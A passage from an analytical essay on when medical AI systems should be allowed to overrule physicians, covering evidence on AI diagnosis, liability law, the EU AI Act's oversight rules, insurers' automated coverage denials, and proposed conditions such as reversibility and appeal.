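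Their argument has two main steps. The first is that AI alone already matches or beats physicians alone on these tasks, and that its lead will grow as models improve and physicians lose skills they no longer practise. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes the studies they cite. In 159 simulated consultations, physician evaluators rated history-taking favourably 85% of the time for Google's AMIE system and 50% of the time for doctors. OpenAI's o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of 302 of those cases. In a 2023 trial, a voice-based system that adjusted diabetes patients' insulin got them to the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

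Second, Emanuel and colleagues argue that physicians who check a system that performs better than they do will make its results worse. They cite the 106 experiments that Vaccaro's team combined, and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which physicians with AI did no better than AI alone.

This second step doesn't fully support their conclusion. In Vaccaro's experiments, the person had the final say. If a doctor overrides the system too often, a hospital has reason to take away her final say, but the system could still use what she knows and observes, as Dean's transplant model used the experts' estimates.

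Emanuel and colleagues also point to chess, where computers alone had overtaken the best human-computer teams by 2017. But a chess program has complete information about the board, while a medical system often has only what somebody has asked, measured or typed in. The studies usually supply this information in a form the system can use. In a study that Bean and colleagues published in February 2026, language models given written medical scenarios identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, but members of the public who had to describe the same scenarios to the models did so less than 34.5% of the time.

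Medical Economics reports that Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge some of these weaknesses in their article: most of their evidence comes from simulations, some recent studies found physicians as good as AI or better, and robots can't perform operations or deliver babies alone.

### The American Medical Association's reply

John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), rejected the conclusion. He asked Owens whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department, and said that performing a diagnostic test isn't the practice of medicine. What patients want matters, but it doesn't show which treatment is better. And if a system were better at finding heart attacks, patients would benefit whether or not its work counted as medicine.

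His objections to the evidence are stronger. TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* reports that he criticised the article for relying on simulations and unblinded studies, and noted that not all the studies support its claim. Emanuel answered that ChatGPT is less than four years old and that the forecast concerns the next four years. That is a fair answer to the claim that the systems aren't ready now, but the trials are still lacking.

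A better diagnosis also doesn't always lead to better health. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Sumant Ranji argues that decades of research on improving the quality of care are a reason for caution. Researchers in that field distinguish what clinicians do from what happens to patients. Hindustan Times mentions a 2026 trial in Kenya in which AI improved diagnoses but didn't significantly reduce treatment failure.

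Both sides have something to gain. Vinod Khosla has investments in OpenAI and Curai Health, and Neal Khosla is Curai's chief executive. TecnoAndroid describes Curai as an online company that treats patients with AI but keeps a medical team for prescriptions and complicated cases. The oncologist Vinay Prasad replies that most essays in *JAMA* come from people who profit from what they recommend, and says he would welcome a rebuttal to every such article from someone without a conflict of interest. The AMA represents physicians, whose work and income are at stake. These interests are a reason to check each side's evidence carefully, but they don't show that either side is wrong.

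The AMA's position may also allow systems more autonomy than Whyte's replies suggest. In June 2026, the AMA adopted policies that treat AI as an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. But under its October framework for systems that perform clinical tasks, clinical authority "should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance", as Kallur reports in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. If a system can earn authority through evidence, the disagreement with Emanuel and colleagues is partly about how much evidence is enough.

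### Must a doctor follow a better system?

Existing law mostly assumes that a person decides. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) argues that doctors in England have no general duty to follow an AI system, even one that is more accurate than the average doctor. An English court asks whether a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what the doctor did, and whether that opinion is logically defensible. Berz also points out that a system that is more accurate than the average doctor may not be more accurate than a particular doctor treating a particular patient.

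She thinks a duty to follow a system's advice could arise if regulators have approved the system, a body such as NICE (which issues clinical guidance for the health service) has endorsed it, and the doctor can understand in clinical terms why it gave that advice. A doctor who then departs from the advice should have a reason, such as a known weakness of the system or something unusual about the patient. The doctor could also be negligent for following advice that contradicts other clinical evidence.

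The last of Berz's three requirements, an explanation, is the most debatable. A heat map of which part of a scan influenced a network doesn't show that the network is right. A record of how often the system has been right when doctors disagreed with it would be more useful. Berz notes that doctors prescribe drugs without knowing the details of the trials because they can rely on clear standards of safety and effectiveness, but that AI approval doesn't yet give them the same assurance. If approval came to require good evidence about disagreements, it would be harder to insist on an explanation as well.

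She also warns that courts may draw conclusions against a hospital that should have kept records of a system's output and didn't. Hospitals therefore have a legal reason to record each disagreement and the doctor's reasoning. The same records, together with outcomes, would show whether to trust the doctor or the system next time.

### Warnings that become hard to ignore

A system with no formal power to overrule a doctor may still do so in practice, because she can expect legal trouble if she ignores it and turns out to be wrong. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, describes a mock-jury study in *NEJM AI* about two cases in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed or lung cancer on a scan. When an AI system had flagged what the radiologist missed, 72.9% of participants sided with the plaintiff in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer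 case. Both percentages were higher than when the system had agreed with the radiologist.

Fewer jurors sided against the radiologist when they also learned the system's error rate. The error rate should matter. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the model was right about 90% of them, but of the people it flagged and the expert had cleared, only 20% were ill. A jury that hears only the 90% figure may think the doctor ignored an almost certain warning.

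Simulated trials may not predict real verdicts, and Bettelheim reports that there are few legal precedents. But patients seem to react similarly. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025) asked 1,606 American adults to imagine receiving the results of a lung scan.

| The radiologist | Participants who chose the follow-up the radiologist recommended | Average rating of the radiologist, out of 10 |
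|---|---|---|
| Worked without AI | 63.0% | 7.45 |
| Agreed with the AI | 63.3% | 7.55 |
| Recommended more testing than the AI | 64.5% | 7.58 |
| Recommended less testing than the AI | 47.9% | 6.82 |

Participants penalised the radiologist only for recommending less testing. A doctor who wants to avoid complaints and lawsuits therefore has a reason to follow the system when it recommends a test, but little reason otherwise.

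She also can't expect others to take much of the blame. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently held physicians more liable than AI vendors, hospitals or regulators. In November 2026, the AMA called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients.

Responsibility becomes harder to assign when a system's advice is binding. Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues (2026), in *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, interviewed 11 Dutch heart specialists and 20 patients about a system for ruling out narrowed heart arteries. Ten of the specialists thought the clinician should remain fully responsible, but one of them added that this would be unfair if strict rules forced him to act on the score. That seems right, and a hospital that lets a system overrule its doctors should take responsibility for what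 the system decides. The AMA's October framework similarly ties accountability to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm.

### The right to override

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to disregard, override or reverse a system's output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it.

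These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed its high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

Article 14 gives people the power to override a system, but it can't ensure that they use that power well. It also doesn't forbid systems from acting alone, because it lets the amount of oversight vary with the risk and the system's autonomy.

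In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. SCHUFA couldn't avoid the rules on automated decisions simply because the lender formally made the final decision.

### When an insurer's system says no

In the United States, insurers often decide whether care is medically necessary before they pay for it. Their systems can therefore overrule a doctor who never uses them. In a lawsuit filed in Minnesota in November 2023, families accused UnitedHealth of using a model called nH Predict to end payment for nursing care that their relatives' doctors considered necessary. The model estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth says it doesn't use the model to make coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge let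 the claims for breach of contract go ahead and dismissed most of the others.

The families allege that over 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed. If so, out of 10,000 denials, patients would appeal 20 and win at least 18. Nobody would have reviewed the other 9,980, a problem known as selective labels, so the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from about 0.2% to almost 100%. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, in which case the 90% figure is too high for denials in general. But some of the sickest patients may be too ill to appeal.

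Several states now limit what insurers' software may do. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed physician or another qualified professional to make any decision that denies, delays or changes care because it isn't medically necessary. Insurers there also may not let software rely only on data about groups of patients. Texas has barred automated systems from making such denials, even in part, since September 2025. The American Medical Association opposes replacing physician review with AI in coverage decisions, according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*.

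A doctor can sign a decision without reviewing the case. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of an automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. (Cigna disputed ProPublica's account of how the system worked.) A reviewer who works that quickly is like the person in the off-switch game who approves everything. A law that requires a human decision protects patients only if the reviewer has enough time, the patient's records and a real opportunity to disagree.

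### Testing conditions for overruling

A system should have to meet some conditions before its output overrules a person's judgement. Five plausible conditions give very different results in four of these cases.

| | Insulin doses within a doctor's limits | AI flags a scan that a radiologist cleared | Block on a pair of drugs | Denial of nursing care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the dispute about facts? | Mostly, once the doctor has set a target | Yes | Partly | Partly |
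| Will outcomes show who was right? | Yes, in blood sugar readings | Often, after more tests | Sometimes | Rarely, if the patient goes without care |
| Is there a record of similar disagreements? | Very little | Seldom | One trial, which ended early | Only for appeals |
| Can someone undo a mistake? | Usually | Usually, if the result is another scan | Not always | Often not |
| Can someone appeal in time? | Yes | Yes | Not always | Few do |

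A system should overrule a person only in a factual dispute, because accuracy can't settle how much a patient should value avoiding a bleed. A system can still act when someone has already made the value judgement, as UpDoc does when it works towards a doctor's target. Insurers' denials are harder to defend on these grounds, because "medically necessary" mixes a prediction about recovery with a judgement about how much benefit is worth paying for.

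**Independent outcomes.** If the system's decision determines which outcomes are recorded, those records can't show that the decision was right. A patient who loses her nursing care and goes home may recover or deteriorate, but nobody sees how she would have done in the nursing home. An appeal panel's decision is useful evidence, but it is still a judgement, not an outcome.

Before a system may overrule people, it needs a record of its disagreements with them, because high overall accuracy and a short trial aren't enough. Utah's physicians check 250 renewals in each class of drug. If they found no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. That may be acceptable for a renewal that a pharmacist will also see, but it is far too high for a decision that could kill the patient. The reviewers would also need to know what happened to the patients, because the reviewers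 might have made the same mistakes as the system.

**Reversibility.** In the off-switch example, reducing the loss from a bad action from 20 to 2 lowered the error rate at which asking stopped being worthwhile from 46% to 8%. Reversible actions are therefore the best candidates for autonomy. But an action isn't reversible just because someone can cancel it. The Philadelphia clinicians could get a block lifted, but by then their patients had already gone without treatment for some time.

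A system that overrules a person needs an appeal process that is quick enough to prevent the harm and easy enough for a sick person to use. An insurer could also pay independent doctors to review a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed. This would catch some mistakes that appeals miss and give a much better estimate of how often the system is wrong.

A system may interrupt someone without meeting all five conditions. When an AI system flags a scan that a radiologist has cleared, a hospital can require a second reading, which costs little and leaves the decision with people. Starting treatment automatically would need far stronger evidence.

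Some insulin pumps come close to meeting all five. They stop delivering insulin when the wearer's blood sugar falls below a set level, even though she had programmed them to continue. Bergenstal and colleagues (2013) tested one on 247 people with type 1 diabetes in *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia*. Over three months, a combined measure of how low blood sugar fell at night and for how long was 37.5% lower with the feature than without it, and average blood sugar control didn't get worse. The pump uses a fixed threshold rather than a learned model, but it does overrule a person, often while she is asleep and can't be asked. She can restart the insulin if she wakes up and disagrees, and the pump restarts it after two hours if she doesn't respond.
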